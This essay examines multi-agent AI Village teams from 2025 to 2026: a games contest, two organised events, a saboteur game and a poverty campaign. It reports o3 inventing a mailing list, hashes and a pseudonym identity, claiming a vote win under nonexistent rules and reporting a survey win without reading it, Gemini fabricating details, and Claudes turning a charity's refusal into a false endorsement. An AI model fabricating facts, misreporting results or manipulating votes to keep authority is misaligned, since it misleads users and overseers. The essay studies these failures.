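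Competition did not protect the agents here, and it may have made things worse. A seller who believes demand is shifting wants to act before its rivals, and checking takes time. o3 could benefit from exposing Opus's discount, but no agent stood to gain by telling the others that the bear subsidy was fake. Still, Gemini's likely customers were the people joking about bears. The nonsense statistics did show what that audience found funny, and a bear may have sold as well as a flower would have.

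### The games contest

The Village's second contest was a better test of what sharing information does. From 18 to 22 August 2025, seven agents had three hours a day to complete as many games as they could. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had just joined the four agents that had run the stores. In their opening message, on AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), the staff restricted the agents to free games, advised them to avoid any that needed quick reactions, and forbade cheating. They promised victory to the agent that showed the most impressive skill, a slightly different criterion from completing the most games.

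The agents won no games, by Binksmith's count. The Claude-written summary on AI Digest's page lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner and credits it with finishing a game of Mahjong solitaire, but Binksmith found that the model had not matched a single pair of tiles. Claude Opus 4 announced a win at Minesweeper after flagging four of the ten mines. The staff still judged Opus 4 the best of the seven because it solved one of a set of six word puzzles and made progress at 2048. Agents have improved a great deal since. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games in four days, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026).

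In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid, merging equal tiles into one of double the value, and wins by making a tile worth 2048. The game suited the agents because it needs only four keys and has no time limit, and even random moves make some progress. Opus 4 spent most of the week on it and reached a score of 3,036. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried and abandoned chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper, then followed Opus 4 to 2048 and finished with 3,076.

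Grok 4 had less success with imitation. After failing to finish a game of chess, it briefly switched to Minesweeper, which GPT-5 was playing. There was little to learn from GPT-5's choice, because GPT-5 could not see the board properly and its moves were about as good as random ones. Grok 4 could barely operate its tools anyway.

Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes copying as a general pattern. Agents announced which games were going well, others switched to those games, and those that switched ended with higher totals than they would have had alone. The evidence for the higher totals comes from reruns with the same goal, in which the staff stopped the agents from sharing information in the group chat. In those reruns, the agents stayed with whichever game they had landed on first.

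These reruns are unusual for the Village because the staff deliberately changed one condition. They suggest that an agent playing an unsuitable game often fails to recognise that the game is the problem, and that news of another agent's progress gives it a reason to try a different one. But Tekofsky reports the result in one sentence, without scores or the number of runs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Closing the chat may also have done more than withhold tips, since any message from another agent could break a loop.

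The open chat didn't influence every agent, either. GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute of starting and stuck with it except for a day and a half spent on a scoresheet. Gemini tried more than 19 games, but mostly because it kept deciding that the current one was broken.

Tekofsky says the sharing "backfired on the competition itself". If Sonnet gets its best score by copying Opus 4's choice, the final table is a weaker measure of how well Sonnet chooses games. That would hardly matter for a team with a common goal, where the copying would be useful.

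None of this is evidence for mixing models. The reruns changed what the agents could tell one another, but didn't test a different set of models. The one clearly successful case of copying was between two Claudes, and a team made up of a single model might have done the same with a shared chat. The stores are even less informative about mixing because each agent ran its own. Anthropic has had Claude models run a shop, but with different customers and tools, so it isn't a close comparison.

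A mix of models could help because agents from different developers might start with a wider range of games than seven copies of one model would, and copying helps only if an agent has found something worth copying. The August contest only modestly supports this, because several agents chose the same games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 all tried chess, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and the same two Claudes all tried Minesweeper. To test the idea, the staff would have to run a mixed team and a team of copies on the same goal, each with the chat open and with it closed, and count how many different games the agents tried before they began to follow one another.

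## How one agent's false belief became the team's: the 2025 park event

In the games contest, following a teammate helped because the teammate had found a better game. Two months earlier, the same readiness to follow had led four agents to search for a 93-person list that never existed. They were working on the Village's second goal, organising an event in a San Francisco park. The goal ran from mid-May to 18 June 2025 and ended in a modest success that owed much to human help.

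### A story and a hundred guests

The agents chose the goal themselves, with some steering. During a four-day break after the charity drive, they wrote more than 160 sentences of science fiction together and wanted to keep writing. The staff thought a story alone was an underwhelming project for a team of leading models. Binksmith passed on ideas from viewers, including a physical event for 100 people, which AI Digest says was Binksmith's favourite. The agents combined the two by committing to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

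The agents had little trouble with the story. GPT-4.1 wrote all of it in the chat within hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it into Google Slides, according to *Season 2 Recap*, the AI Digest staff's account of the goal. "Resonance" is about Elian, whose power over an energy called flux makes them an enemy of the state. At three points the audience votes on what Elian does next.

Finding a venue was much harder. o3 began the search with a made-up budget, which Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution was $2,000. The agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets, considering wheelchair access and audiovisual connections, but wrote to few of them. Over 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the goal, sent four. Sonnet started negotiating with one venue before learning that the price was $7,500.

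When the public library in Oakland did not answer, Opus concluded that someone would have to phone. Opus realised that none of the agents could, and Sonnet asked the staff to make the call, but o3 insisted that it was handling the calls. A viewer then offered to phone, and pointed out that the agents could book online. By about the twentieth day the staff had lost patience and told the agents to drop the search and pick a park. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park.

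People also supplied a good part of what followed.

| Task | What the agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decided to write a story and hold an event for it | The idea of a 100-person event |
| Venue | Picked Dolores Park | The instruction to stop searching and use a park |
| Invitations | Made a sign-up form and advertised it on Twitter | A warning that the form did not work, and a lesson in pasting links |
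| Host | Asked for a volunteer on Twitter and by email | Larissa Schiavo, who read the story aloud |
| Broadcast | Publicised the link to the stream | A person to film, a laptop and a satellite internet connection |
| Performance | Wrote the story and repaired it during the reading | Counting the votes and noticing a faulty slide |

Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation concerned with whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. She saw Sonnet's tweet on 17 June, the day before the event, and offered to help. Sonnet replied within 15 minutes. When she didn't answer immediately, the agents noted a 17-minute wait and listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". The slides reached her at 6:08 pm on the day of the event, less than an hour before she was due to read them.

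Twenty-three people came. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the evening, Schiavo writes that she knew most of them, though one attendee said they had flown in from Texas. Some of the guests may have come because of her, so the attendance is a poor measure of how well the agents' publicity worked.

After the first vote, the branch the audience had chosen made no sense. Schiavo asked about it in the chat, and the agents edited the slides while everyone waited. The staff credit Opus with the correction, but Schiavo remembers Sonnet as the most helpful. Afterwards the agents tried to order her a cheese pizza as thanks, but they had no credit card. A running club that knew nothing about the agents then walked over with three leftover cheese pizzas.

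### The list of 93 contacts

Once the agents had a park, they needed guests, so Sonnet made the sign-up form and started tweeting. o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people and an alumni group of its own on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told the others about both. AI Digest could find no reason for this.

o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". This was probably the most damaging step, although Sonnet had made an honest mistake. Until then there had only been a claim in the chat. Now there was a file with the right name and the right number in its title, and an agent that came across it could easily conclude that the contacts had once been inside and had gone missing.

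The agents recorded the list in their memories as a fact. For four days o3, Sonnet, Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recover it. According to the Claude-written summary on AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so reporting one implies that someone has opened the file.

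Several people told the agents repeatedly that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. On 13 June, Binksmith wrote in the chat that the agents were categorically wrong, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the information and all of them had then saved it. By then the belief seems to have changed. Binksmith was denying that the sign-up form had received responses that were later lost, whereas the earlier belief was that o3 had a mailing list.

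Opus eventually tried to "rebuild" the file by searching its own mailbox for addresses, and produced a list of the agents and the staff's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had written to. o3 later added some local media outlets. After four days the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

The sources disagree about when this began. The Claude-written summary lists the search under 3 June and the choice of park under 10 June, while the staff say the agents chose the park first. The staff's order fits the date of Binksmith's message better, since 13 June was the fourth working day counting from the 10th.

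Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the false belief. For four agents, that is at least 32 agent-hours, or about a sixth of all the time they had for the goal. They lost those hours in the last days before the event, when it still needed guests. Meanwhile, real people had been signing up. According to AI Digest's summary, Opus opened the sign-up form two days before the event and found eight genuine responses. Nobody can say how many more guests the lost hours would have brought, but the agents could have spent them writing to the people who had signed up instead of looking for imaginary contacts.

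### Where o3's inventions came from

o3 made up other things besides the list. In a review of the agents' characters, Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, also mentions the phone, the budget and some merchandise sales. The staff's best explanation is a habit that they call placeholder expansion, which works in two steps. o3 cannot find a piece of information that it needs, so it fills the gap with something plausible, knowing that it is a stand-in. When it later condenses its memory, it keeps the stand-in and loses the remark that it made it up. From then on its prompt contains a false statement that looks like all the true ones.

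In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how the staff tested this by giving agents fresh memories and simple tasks, such as opening a Twitter account or building a personal website. o3 got stuck on the first task and proposed a made-up name and password. For the website, it invented a person named Alex Doe. The staff found that o3 invented data and forgot it was fake far more often than the other models did, and they call this a habit that none of the others have.

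The test starts from an empty memory, so this particular o3's history can't explain the inventing. But Tekofsky gives no counts, and the examples show the inventing more clearly than the forgetting. No one has traced the 93 contacts back to a note in which o3 called them a placeholder.

The name Olivia Zhao shows the second step more clearly. During the venue search, a viewer suggested that venues might be treating emails signed by an AI model as spam, and the agents picked human pseudonyms. o3's was Olivia Zhao, and its teammates started using the name in the chat. At the event, o3 insisted to Schiavo that this was its name and that it had a mobile phone, apparently having come to treat the pseudonym as a fact about itself.

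Binksmith has suggested another explanation, though without much confidence. o3 tends to write like a busy professional, handing out tasks and reporting on emails. In the Village it has to start a computer session to look something up, so it can't check facts in the middle of a message. It may instead write what a competent organiser would be expected to say, including mentions of a contact list, a budget and a phone. This would explain why o3 makes such claims, and it is compatible with the first explanation, which is mainly about why o3 goes on believing them.

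### Why the others believed it

If the other agents had asked about the invented list, o3 would have lost some time and the team very little. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", the agents' tendency to welcome nearly anything a teammate says. In her example, both Claudes enthusiastically supported technical advice from o3 that did not work.

AI Digest's tally of requests to and from o3 suggests that this tendency is general. Over o3's whole time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% of its 192 recorded requests and followed through on 71%. In turn, o3 agreed to all 51 requests that others made of it, so the agents seem to agree by default rather than out of special deference to o3. The tally covers requests, not statements of fact, so it is only indirect evidence about the contact list.

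The agents also had little means of checking the claim. None of them could see o3's screen, its notes or its supposed Slack group. They could look for the contact list, but they had often been unable to open real shared files since the charity drive, so an agent that couldn't find the list would naturally blame another fault in Google Drive.

Memory then made the belief hard to remove. Tekofsky illustrates the problem using Gemini's misclicks. If an agent has recorded 37 interface errors and a person tells it that the interface is fine, the correction is one line against 37 when the agent next shortens its notes. The search for the list would have had the same effect, because each session spent looking gave an agent more to write down about the list, while a denial gave it one line. Kozobarich adds that these summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts that went with them. The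 effect also occurs outside the Village. She cites an experiment in which other researchers had agents support a falsehood with persuasive but bogus evidence in a group discussion, and the agents exposed to it later remembered the falsehood as true.

If this account is right, corrections should work better when they come early, and one earlier episode fits. On 15 May, o3 proposed paying for a venue with "the shared Agent Village credit card". Before any agent had spent a day looking for the card, Binksmith replied that it didn't exist, and the agents promptly turned to crowdfunding and ticket sales. But the correction only ended their belief in the card, and the made-up budget kept shaping the venue search for weeks.

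But the agents did not retain everything they were told. While working on the same goal, Gemini made some attractive pictures for the story and emailed one to all its teammates, who received it but ignored it. Unlike the list, the picture was real and would have been useful. AI Digest says it doesn't know what determines which information agents retain. One difference is that o3 presented the list together with a job for Sonnet, and the job produced a file that needed explaining.

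Agents are sometimes right to insist that a file exists when people tell them it doesn't. In August 2025 the Village's agents asked the staff to help them find a spreadsheet called the Environment Matrix. The staff couldn't find it either and assumed it was another hallucination, while the agents suspected the staff of deceiving them. The spreadsheet existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich describes what is probably the same incident as a search for a hallucinated document, but Tekofsky, who was on the staff, says the file turned up. The agents' mistake in June was to keep searching for four days without asking o3 where the 93 names had come from.

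### The vote on o3's leadership

o3's claims carried further because it had put itself in charge. At some point it gave itself the title of ops lead, and from then on it was keen to instruct the others. In AI Digest's tally, only o4-mini, which was in the Village for about a day, directed others more often per hour relative to how often they directed it. Tekofsky calls this an "assumption of ownership". The inventions reinforced it, since a team that believes one member has the phone, the budget and the contacts has to go through that member.

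Around the time of the event, viewers grew tired of o3's orders and urged the agents to hold an election. Sonnet voted to keep o3, Opus voted to replace it, and Gemini missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 then announced that it would stay because, under the stated rules, a missing vote counted as a vote for the current leader, though no rules had been stated. o3 also wrote a list of pros and cons that favoured keeping it as leader.

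The agents next asked people who should lead, in a survey sent out after the event. Without looking at the responses, o3 reported that it had won. Sonnet did look, and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. According to AI Digest, these nine wanted the leadership to rotate, while the others were split among individual agents. o3 gave way and made a calendar with Sonnet first, from 24 June, and itself last. The agents barely tried the rotation, because the merchandise contest began two days later and each agent was then working for itself.

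It is unclear whether o3 was lying. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Binksmith for The Cognitive Revolution, thought the invented rule could have been a random error but found the unread survey harder to excuse. Binksmith thought the rule might be another case of o3 making up something businesslike. He offered no such explanation for the survey, and said he had become a little less keen to use o3 for his own work. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had never caught o3 stating an intention to lie in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of such reasoning from all the agents and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. Intent matters for predicting what o3 would do elsewhere, but its teammates needed to open the survey whether or not o3 was lying.

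### Three model families and one unchecked claim

Sonnet's count was the best check made during the whole goal, and it required only one agent to look at the results once. Rivalry does not explain it, since Sonnet had just voted to keep o3 as leader. By contrast, when o3 exposed Opus's false discount during the merchandise contest a few weeks later, it was competing with Opus for customers.

Sonnet checked the survey but not the list, even though it had made the empty file itself and so began with better evidence than anyone that there were no contacts inside. That the survey was easier to check may be part of the reason. Its responses were in one known place and could show that o3 was wrong. Nobody knew where the list was supposed to be, so an agent that failed to find it could always suppose it was in a folder it hadn't searched. Asking o3 for its source, or for a few of the names, would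 have worked better.

The team that searched for the list had two Claudes, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Models with different training should not all make the same mistake, and only o3, the OpenAI model, made this one. The other three copied o3's view into their notes without forming their own about whether the list existed. Soon all four memories agreed, based only on o3's claim. If nobody checks an agent's claims, varying the other models on the team does not reduce how often its errors get through.

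Mixing different models may even have done harm here, because it brought in o3. AI Digest suspects that the venue search would have gone much better with a Claude in charge, and a team of four Claudes would not have had o3's list to look for. But the Claudes accepted the claim as readily as Gemini did. Later that year, one of them misread a charity's polite refusal, and they turned it into a false endorsement. Leaving out o3 would have removed the agent that made the most false claims, but the others would still have been prone to believe such claims. Nobody has rerun the event with copies of a single model, so we can only guess how much that would have helped.

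### The removal of o3

o3 carried on in the same way after it lost the leadership. A week after the event, a viewer was promoting a scheme for organising the agents' work, and o3 claimed that the team had been tracking the relevant measures since March, with an 18% improvement in speed. The Village had not started until April. When people pressed it, o3 admitted that the document existed only in its own drafts, and Opus and Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it. This time the claim collapsed within a day, according to AI Digest's Claude-written summary, because somebody asked to see the evidence and the other agents answered for themselves.

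o3 could describe the remedy, too. In a week that autumn when the agents' goal was to help one another with recurring problems, it asked its teammates to prompt it with a "ground-truth check", a question about whether anyone else could reproduce what it was seeing. That question, put to o3 in June, would probably have ended the search for the list on the first day.

The staff eventually solved the problem by retiring o3 at the end of November 2025, after it had, by Tekofsky's account, repeatedly spread hallucinated information for months. AI Digest dates the retirement to Sunday 30 November, while o3's own memory gives Friday the 28th, which must have been its last working day. It had been active for 520 hours. The Claude-written profile on its page calls it the team's "essential infrastructure backbone", which is hard to reconcile with the staff's decision to remove it.

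Binksmith wrote in June 2026 that the staff had retired disruptive agents only in rare cases and had not needed to for many months. Newer models are part of the reason. By early 2026 Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2, a later model from o3's developer, invent a phone or a budget, or abandon a goal for spreadsheets. Retiring an agent stops it from making new false claims but does not delete the old ones from its teammates' notes.

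## How agents caught one another's errors: the 2026 event and later team tasks

In June 2026, a year after the park gathering, the staff asked a new Village team to organise an event for people in San Francisco. Fifteen guests came, eight fewer than in 2025, but this time the agents found many of their own mistakes before anyone arrived. The team mixed models from four developers, but the details of which agents noticed which mistakes mostly favour explanations other than that mixture.

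### The event at The Fold

The goal began on Monday 8 June with the four agents then in #best: Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google DeepMind and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI. They found a venue in less than a day, after the 2025 team had failed for weeks to find one. The staff had assigned Schiavo, the volunteer host from the park, to help. She suggested two places, and the agents all chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people. Schiavo signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon, according to a Claude-written summary from AI Digest, the team had a paid venue, a sign-up page and a date, Saturday 13 June from 7 to 10 pm.

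GPT-5.5 did most of the logistics, including the schedule, the print files, emails to the venue and a to-do list for Schiavo. Gemini handled the printed material and the activity stations, and Opus ran the rehearsal of the live demonstration. Claude Fable 5 joined the Village on the second day and built two web apps for guests, a table game called Prompt Relay and a projected page called the Artifact Wall, where guests could post haiku and headlines. Schiavo did the shopping, collected the printing and tested the projector. The agents still duplicated work. On the day of the event, Opus wrote a one-page guide for two human helpers, and Gemini immediately announced the same file as its own.

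Sign-ups reached 37 after AI Digest's newsletter went out, and eventually passed 70. About one in five of those people came.

The materials that agents made for guests are a better basis for comparing the 2025 and 2026 events than attendance, because both teams made their own and could have checked them. Attendance is harder to compare because the 2026 team, unlike the 2025 team, had a rented room and an experienced organiser from the start, but only five working days to prepare. In 2025, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 shared a poster that was a solid block of yellow, Claude Opus 4 made a QR code from the wrong file, and a person had to point out that the sign-up form didn't work. In 2026 the agents found most of the reported faults themselves. Both teams included models from different developers, so that mix can't explain the improvement.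 The most obvious possible explanation is that the models improved over the year.

### The checks before the doors opened

| Fault | Who introduced it | Who noticed | Different developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong street in the venue's address | Unclear | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unclear |
| Venue's Wi-Fi login posted in the chat | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| Dead end at a station, outdated signs | The original four agents | Claude Fable 5 | Partly |
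| Two faults in the print files | Probably Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Probably |
| Spam on the guest wall | Outside promoters | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not applicable |

The simplest case was the address of The Fold. The team had it on 29th Street instead of 26th, and Opus caught the mistake before it reached the flyers. The correct address was easy to look up, so any agent that checked could have caught the error.

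Fable's walkthrough was more inventive. It played "Sam", a shy guest with no technical knowledge who won't ask for help, and went through every handout and sign. Sam got stuck at the second station because the instructions led nowhere and there was no prepared example. The schedule sign gave old times, and a web page still had broken code from a bad paste five days earlier. The team had also printed material for a "demo bowl" that the programme never used. Fable graded each problem by severity, and the agents fixed them all that day.

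On Wednesday, just before the deadline for the print files, Fable found two more serious faults. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* mentions a poster whose QR codes disappeared when the software converted it to PDF. The page lists this poster under the Sam walkthrough, but on the day of the walkthrough the team still had a rule against printing QR codes, which it dropped on Wednesday at Schiavo's urging. The missing codes were therefore probably one of the two print faults. The software gave no warning, so only an agent that opened the finished PDF would have noticed them. Nobody had checked o3's yellow poster that way, or if anyone had, they hadn't acted on what they saw.

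The spam appeared half an hour before the doors opened. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran a script that hid the team's 12 test entries from the wall, and Opus saw that the two entries after them were advertisements. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the moderation key but had paused and didn't respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in the Village's other room, was following the team's chat through the history search tool. It found the key in a configuration file and hid both entries. Both Gemini agents came from the same developer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could step in only because it was running and could get the key.

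In most of these catches, the two models came from different developers, but the team's makeup made that almost inevitable. The first four agents came from four developers, and after Fable joined, nine of the ten possible pairs were still from different developers. Testing whether models catch other families' errors better than their own family's would require a team with many pairs from the same developer and many from different developers, and a count of the errors each agent saw but did not correct.

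### Fresh eyes or a different model

Fable, a Claude model like Opus 4.8, found the most faults. It noticed things that a Claude, a GPT, a Gemini and a Kimi had all missed, so a difference in developer can't explain why it was useful.

AI Digest's explanation is that Fable, the newest agent, "had the least attachment to the plans". The other four had helped design the stations and had notes on how each one was supposed to work, which can make errors harder to notice, as when people proofread their own writing. Fable, like a guest, had little more than the signs to go on.

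If that is right, a team of copies could get most of the benefit by starting one more copy with an empty memory and asking it to be Sam. The staff know how to do this, since they gave agents fresh memories when they tested o3's habit of inventing data. Nobody gave the same handouts to an Opus 4.8 with no notes, which would have shown how much of Fable's success came from being new to the project. Fable was also a newer model than Opus and may have been better at the job, and playing a guest may have helped whichever agent did it. The print faults suggest that being new to the project wasn't the only reason for Fable's success, because Fable found them on its second day, when it was already building parts of the event itself.

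### Three wrong answers about a coat hanger

During the evening, a guest named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus as a blank white rectangle.

The three answers were incompatible, so anyone listening knew at once that at least two of the agents were wrong. If three copies of one model had all reported a knife, their agreement would have sounded like confirmation. The mix of models therefore revealed that there was an error, but it couldn't supply the right answer, which the audience learned from the person holding the hanger. A vote would have split three ways, and picking the most confident agent wouldn't have helped because all three were confident.

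The agents' poor view was probably the common cause. One of them wrote afterwards that they had been "narrating into a keyhole", and Opus's white rectangle may mean that it had no usable picture. A fourth developer's model with the same view would probably have produced a fourth guess. Asking for a closer look would have been better, but AI Digest doesn't report that any of them did.

Toshi also told the agents that the event felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus admitted that they had played it safe because they were afraid of failing in front of people. The earlier checks had all tested whether things worked. Fable had imagined a guest too shy to ask for help, but not one who would tell the agents they were dull.

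### Losing a model the day before

Schiavo arrived at The Fold at 1:19 pm on Friday 12 June to test the equipment, and Fable confirmed that its apps worked in the room. At 2:21 pm San Francisco time, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall. Fable missed the event and was away from the Village for about three weeks.

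The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, so Opus kept working. It took over handling faults in Fable's apps, while GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script. The apps were ordinary websites that ran without Fable, and guests posted 13 entries on the wall.

A team made up only of copies of Fable 5 would have stopped the day before its event. The staff could have given the copies' plain-text notes to another model, but it would have had only a day to learn the plans. A team of Opus 4.8 copies would have carried on as normal, as would the Opus half of a team split between Opus and Fable, which are both Anthropic models. Using more than one model protected the team in June. It would have needed a second developer's models only if all of Anthropic's models had become unavailable.

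A team with agents from different suppliers is more likely to lose at least one agent than a team of copies, but much less likely to lose them all. Suppose each of four suppliers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. A team of copies then has a 1% chance of losing all its agents. A team with one agent from each supplier has about a 4% chance of losing at least one, but only a one-in-100-million chance of losing all four. The real chance of losing all four is higher, because suppliers can fail together. A directive covering all American AI companies would have removed the models of three of the four developers at The Fold, leaving only Kimi.

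The team also lost agents for shorter periods, and mixing models didn't protect it from this. When Schiavo gave the cue to open the show, Opus was consolidating its memory and took 69 seconds to respond, after a reminder from GPT-5.5. Kimi twice went silent when its turn came, and Opus covered for it the second time. The team had rehearsed the demonstration without a fault two days earlier. Kimi wrote afterwards that it, too, had been consolidating its memory. Every model has to do this in the Village's scaffold, so the remedy is to schedule it. Kimi proposed never consolidating during a live slot.

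### A week of demanding clients

From 29 June to 3 July, the agents in #best competed to be the best AI assistant. Each day one of them played a human client, such as a marine biologist seeking a grant or the head of a food charity, and the others did the client's work. By Thursday, Fable was back and Claude Sonnet 5 had joined.

Some of the errors the agents caught were simple arithmetic mistakes. On Thursday, Fable played Nadia Ferreira, who owned a printing studio and had $9,500 to produce a festival programme. GPT-5.5, which handled the money, found a mistake in the sums for two rival sign suppliers and settled the cost at $3,450. The mistake was probably Kimi's, since Kimi was responsible for signs. When Nadia demanded 5,000 copies of a booklet, the team used the budget to persuade her to accept 1,200.

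Kimi had already sent a spreadsheet link that led to an error page, and the replacement link failed too, so Kimi had presumably not tested it. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* also reports that the agent had been silent for hours before delivering its figures.

Gemini 3.5 Flash caused the most trouble. For Nadia, it made up an email address, a street address, two dates and a 48-hour delay for ink to dry. It also quoted a supplier's stock and price for some paper, then admitted that it had never searched the web. AI Digest reports that the other agents caught all of these inventions. On Friday, Sonnet 5 played a bookshop owner, and Gemini got the name of the shop's cat wrong, invented members of staff and published a page with the wrong raffle prize. Sonnet told Gemini to take the page down and said it was the third time that day Gemini had published something without asking.

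These corrections were quick, whereas the 2025 team spent four days looking for o3's contact list. The roles probably explain much of the difference. A client is supposed to inspect the work and may refuse it, while the 2025 agents agreed to nearly everything a teammate asked. Sonnet, playing the bookshop owner, also knew many of the correct details, so it could reject a wrong name for the cat without looking anything up. A real client would have known the cat's name too, but might not have known how long ink takes to dry.

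The competition gave each agent another reason to find fault with its rivals, as the merchandise contest may have done for o3. At the end of the week the agents voted unanimously for Opus 4.8 as the best assistant, largely because it had been reliable, unlike Gemini.

Gemini kept making things up after other agents caught it. In November the Village took a census of the world's AI agents, and Gemini drafted 11 summaries that cited posts which did not exist. Claude Fable 5.2 put Gemini's contributions on hold. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes Gemini's apologies as fast and sincere, but says it usually offers "a new promise, not a changed process". A drawback of including a weaker model is that its teammates spend time auditing it that they could have spent on their own work.

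The other agents needed checking too. Kimi, which had been careless with links, later noticed that some "replication results" DeepSeek-V3.2 had given it for a study came from a random number generator. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* mentions that other agents audited Opus's account of its own work that autumn and revised it downward, and Opus published the corrections.

### The saboteur game

A checker can also be wrong. In March 2026, three months before the event, the staff had 12 agents build a role-playing game for web browsers while some of them secretly tried to sabotage it. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), each agent privately rolled a die every morning. An agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the code, while the others had to keep them out.

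The agents could hold up to four meetings a day, and an agent needed three others to agree before calling one. At each meeting, they had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote. Whoever received a majority of the votes left the project until the next day and didn't reveal their role until the debrief that afternoon. With 12 dice, there are two saboteurs a day on average, but on about one day in nine there are none. Removing anyone on those days would have been a mistake, but the agents didn't know how many saboteurs there were.

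Saboteurs got two egg references into the finished game, out of more than 300 proposed code changes. Most of those changes were honest, so the ratio is a poor measure of how often saboteurs were found. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* gives a more useful count. Four agents were caught (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1), and two others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each succeeded once, on their second try. Even this count overstates how well the agents detected sabotage, because Haiku announced its plan in the group chat, GPT-5.1 lost its nerve, and Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to take part. On the last day, the agents repeatedly declared their defence perfect while one of the egg references was already in the game.

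In the clearest case, the saboteur and the agent that caught it were both instances of Claude Opus 4.5. The second instance, in the Claude Code scaffold, ran an automated check that flagged the saboteur's code, and the team unanimously voted the saboteur out within minutes. A check with fixed rules gives the same result whichever model runs it, so agents don't need different training to catch one another this way. This single case shows that copies of a model can sometimes spot one another's errors, but not that they are generally good at it.

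The game also produced false accusations. On the first day, GPT-5 had technical problems and was unusually quiet, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 decided that the irregular spacing in GPT-5's code spelled out a hidden message about eggs. Kozobarich explains that there was no such message, and that DeepSeek had assigned letters to the spaces itself. Every other agent, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted with DeepSeek, although any of them could have tested the claim by looking at the code. GPT-5 apologised, even though it was never a saboteur.

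The team also removed the Claude Code agent after a technical failure. The staff confirmed the next day that the fault was real, but the agents did not reverse their decision. One wrote in its memory that the Claude Code agent had falsely claimed to have platform problems.

Later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to the message and its timestamp. Sonnet insisted that they were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some of the other agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5 then apologised for spreading unverified information, even though it had been right.

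## How beliefs and goals drifted over weeks

In the saboteur game, the agents came to doubt one agent's correct observation in less than a day. Other beliefs in the Village changed more slowly, over weeks. Drift occurs when the beliefs or activity of an agent or team gradually move away from the facts or the assigned goal. Agents have inflated a claim by repeating it, one agent has come to misread its whole situation, and others have replaced the staff's goal with their own work. Models from several developers were present in each case, and they sometimes spread the drift, occasionally stopped it, and often did neither.

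### A refusal that became an endorsement

In autumn 2025, the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and four Claudes emailed charities about it. According to Tekofsky, only Heifer International replied. Two of its representatives turned the tool down, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich describes a single refusal that was probably automated, but the staff's account is more specific.

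Opus understood Heifer's reply, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and so must have reviewed the tool. Sonnet told the chat that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. Any agent could have questioned how a refusal counted as validation. Instead, the other Claudes repeated the supposed endorsement in their own emails and exaggerated it.

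| Agent | What it told people about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable, and a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had adopted the tool and saw potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide |
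| GPT-5 | A similar endorsement, in only seven emails |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing false, in seven emails |

Some of the false details were based on real events. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. Agents made up other details entirely. Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign, agents were writing that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut its manual screening time by 90%.

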